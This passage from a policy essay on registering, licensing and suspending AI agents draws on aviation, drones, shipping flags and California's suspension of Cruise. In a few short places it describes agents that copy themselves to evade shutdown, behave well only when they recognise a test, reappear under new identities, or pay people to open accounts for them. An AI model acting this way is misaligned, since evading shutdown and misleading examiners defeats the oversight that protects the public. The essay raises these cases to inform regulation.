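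Constantly checking agents against the register would make thousands of businesses dependent on it. If the register went offline, companies would have to refuse every agent, so that one technical fault could halt a large amount of trade, or accept them all. An attacker could then keep a suspended agent operating by knocking the register offline. Web browsers have had the same problem with revoked security certificates, and many accept a site when the check gets no answer.

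Shutting an agent down abruptly can also cause harm. A regulator that grounds a fleet of aircraft lets the planes in the air land first. Likewise, an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine store should hand control to a person or a simpler program before anyone shuts the agent down.

Pearson raises the longer-term worry that repeated shutdowns could leave only the agents that can evade the switch to copy themselves, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to multiply. This risk seems small for the purchasing agent, which the firm would repair or replace. It is more serious for agents that nobody controls and that can pay for their own computing.

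### California's suspension of Cruise

California used this kind of power against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given Cruise one permit to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them to the public. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

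On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended both permits. Its grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that its driverless testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public. According to the DMV, Cruise had not told officials about the dragging and had shown them a video that ended before it. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that its staff had meant to play the whole recording, but that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that the staff had not pointed out the dragging.

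The suspension had no fixed end date, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. It recalled 950 of them to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for leaving the dragging out of crash reports to the federal road safety regulator. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

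The DMV could act before a court decided who had caused the crash because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Cruise also had so much invested that it had strong reason to obey. But its other driverless cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash, partly because the DMV did not have a full account of it at first. An authority overseeing agents would have the same problem if only the provider held the logs. It would need a right to see them and a rule, like California's, that made misleading the authority a ground for suspension.

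A suspension is also easier to enforce against cars than against AI agents. People in San Francisco would have noticed a Cruise taxi driving past with no one at the wheel, but a suspended agent that reappeared under another name would look like any other customer.

### What a licence adds

Cruise's permits were licences, which require the applicant to show in advance that it can do something safely. A register, by contrast, records who is responsible for an agent. In aviation, a regulator approves an aircraft's design, certifies that a particular aircraft is fit to fly, and separately licenses the pilot and the airline.

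Licences for agents would make most sense where an error could do serious damage before anyone could correct it. An agent that moves clients' savings might need a licence that caps each transfer. A hospital agent that changes patients' doses would probably need a licence too, and so might one that opens valves in a waterworks. Registration alone might be enough for an agent that compares mortgages, and agents that book hospital appointments or read water meters could do without a licence.

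Software is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because many copies can be tested at once. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, an examiner needs it to complete about 3,000 test tasks without one. Copies of the agent could do these overnight, whereas a junior doctor might take months. But the result means little if the tests differ from real work, or if the agent recognises them and behaves unusually well.

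A provider can replace an agent's underlying model overnight, so an agent that passes an examination, unlike a person, may soon be a different system from the one tested. Aircraft manufacturers must get approval for significant changes to a certified design. A similar rule for agents would have to define a significant change. Otherwise, providers might retest after every small correction or delay useful repairs to avoid retesting.

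Few governments have enough experts for this work. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" to supply them. The government would set a target, for example that driverless cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers, and license competing private regulators to turn it into technical requirements. Each company would choose its own regulator. Companies might choose the most lenient one, as some websites chose TRUSTe, but the government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients missed the target. This threat is stronger for frequent accidents than for rare disasters, because a lax regulator could operate for years before a disaster exposed it.

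*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes using private bodies under government supervision, but developers could choose whether to seek certification. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. A voluntary scheme creates less of a barrier to new companies than a compulsory licence, but developers could avoid its oversight by not joining. A person harmed by a certified developer's customer might also be unable to sue the only defendant able to pay.

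### Copies and open models

An aircraft's tail number is useful because only one aircraft has it. But a deployer can start 1,000 copies of an agent in seconds, and all of them can show the same identifier. Registering each customer's deployment, as suggested earlier for the office agent, would make one person responsible for all the copies.

The financial requirement would then have to cover the whole deployment. Otherwise an owner could split the business into many small entities, as with the 50 drone companies, and Zucca notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the rule requires a bond of 10 per cent of the money an agent controls, but exempts agents that control less than 10,000 euros. A deployer with 1 million euros would owe 100,000 euros if it used one agent, but nothing if it divided the money equally among 101. Applying the rule to the total controlled by all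 of an owner's agents would close this gap, provided the register recorded who the owner was.

One proposal would make it harder to create many identities by tying them to hardware. A draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would link each identity to a key that nobody can copy or transfer from its security chip. Creating 1,000 identities would therefore require 1,000 devices. The draft has no official standing. It also accepts virtual security chips, which are software and could weaken this limit unless their issuers limited how many they issued. And although the key would stay in its chip, anyone with the agent's software could copy it and run the copy without the identity.

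The third and fourth steps of the suspension also have no effect on a deployer who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because that deployer doesn't need a model supplier or a cloud company. Payment companies and platforms can still refuse the agent, but only if it needs to buy something or log in. Pearson adds that an agent could pay a person to open an account or buy hardware for it. The account would then be in the name of a real person, who might have no money and little idea what the agent was doing.

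People evade transport law too, for example by driving unlicensed or transmitting a false identity from a ship. Governments still register vehicles because most owners comply and evasion has consequences.

### Flags of convenience and foreign agents

Shipowners can choose which country supervises their ships. A Greek shipowner can register a vessel in Liberia or Panama for lower costs or easier rules, even if the vessel never goes there, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, which must effectively control the ships on its register. But the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that other countries cannot refuse to recognise a ship's registration merely because they think that link is missing.

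Agents could change registers more easily than ships can. Pearson notes that an agent could work through servers in several countries and tie each activity to the place with the most favourable law. If countries also required different bonds, an agent's country of registration would affect how risky the agent was to deal with.

In shipping, ports can inspect a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, whatever flag it flies. Cloud companies, payment systems and large platforms could do something similar for agents, which is close to Hadfield's idea of making registration a condition of entering a market. A country could not remove an agent from a foreign register, but it could require its own businesses to refuse to serve the agent.

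False signals would also be a problem for an agent registry. *Is the Captain a Code?* (Bouyayachen, 2026) cites NATO reports of a 2025 surge in false location and identity signals from the "shadow fleet", ships that hide their movements, often to avoid sanctions. Bouyayachen also asks whether flag states can still exercise effective control as algorithms increasingly influence how ships navigate. A state that registered agents would have even less to inspect, because they might never run on a computer inside its borders.

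Honest users have the opposite problem, because a foreign business may not recognise a valid registration. A Brazilian airline could do little with Mari's Estonian code if it did not know what the code proved or how to check it. In aviation, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates by treaty if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. A similar agreement on agents would have to specify how carefully each country checks names, how quickly it reports suspensions, and when it identifies the person behind an agent to a foreign court.

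No such agreement exists, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, has begun discussing the subject. *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* (Fayad, 2026), presented at an ITU workshop on 2 June 2026, argues that existing identity systems were not designed for chains of delegation that cross platforms and organisations, and that no standards cover the whole problem. In Fayad's example, a user's assistant instructs a procurement agent, which deals with a supplier's agent. If each were registered in a different country, suspending the procurement agent would stop that order, but the assistant could use another procurement agent. Fayad spoke for the organisation AI Commons, and the ITU has not adopted his layered model as policy. ITU standards are also normally voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

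### Cost, competition and privacy

Licences can protect established companies from competition. Medieval guilds used registration partly to keep outsiders from entering a trade, and large AI providers could benefit in the same way. If testing and insurance cost 200,000 euros a year, a provider with 100,000 customers would pay 2 euros per customer, while a start-up with 1,000 customers would pay 200.

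Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by keeping registration cheap and requiring licences only for dangerous powers. A start-up could then sell an agent that compares mortgages, and apply for a licence to move customers' money once it had enough customers to make that worthwhile. Public funding for the first round of tests would also help. Some disadvantage would remain in medicine and critical infrastructure, but small airlines also have to meet safety standards, and their passengers would probably not want them exempted.

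Privacy is a harder problem because frequent checks create records. If every supplier asked a central register about the small firm's agent, the register's operator would learn whom the firm buys from and how often. A government could use the same records to watch political groups or journalists who relied on agents.

The rules for drones separate what the public can see from what the police can look up. The FAA limits DiSCVR to law enforcement because it exposes personal data, including data on young operators, and agencies must sign an agreement on how they will use it. AULA makes a similar separation for agents by keeping names out of its public registry. Drone operators still lose some privacy, since the drone's signal shows their location to anyone nearby.

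For agents, the register could remove most of the trail with a small technical change, by giving each agent a signed statement that its entry was valid for the next hour. Suppliers could check the signature without contacting the register, so the register's operator would not learn about individual orders. A suspended agent could not renew its statement, but it could keep trading for up to an hour. Banks and hospitals might find that too long and insist on checking the register each time.
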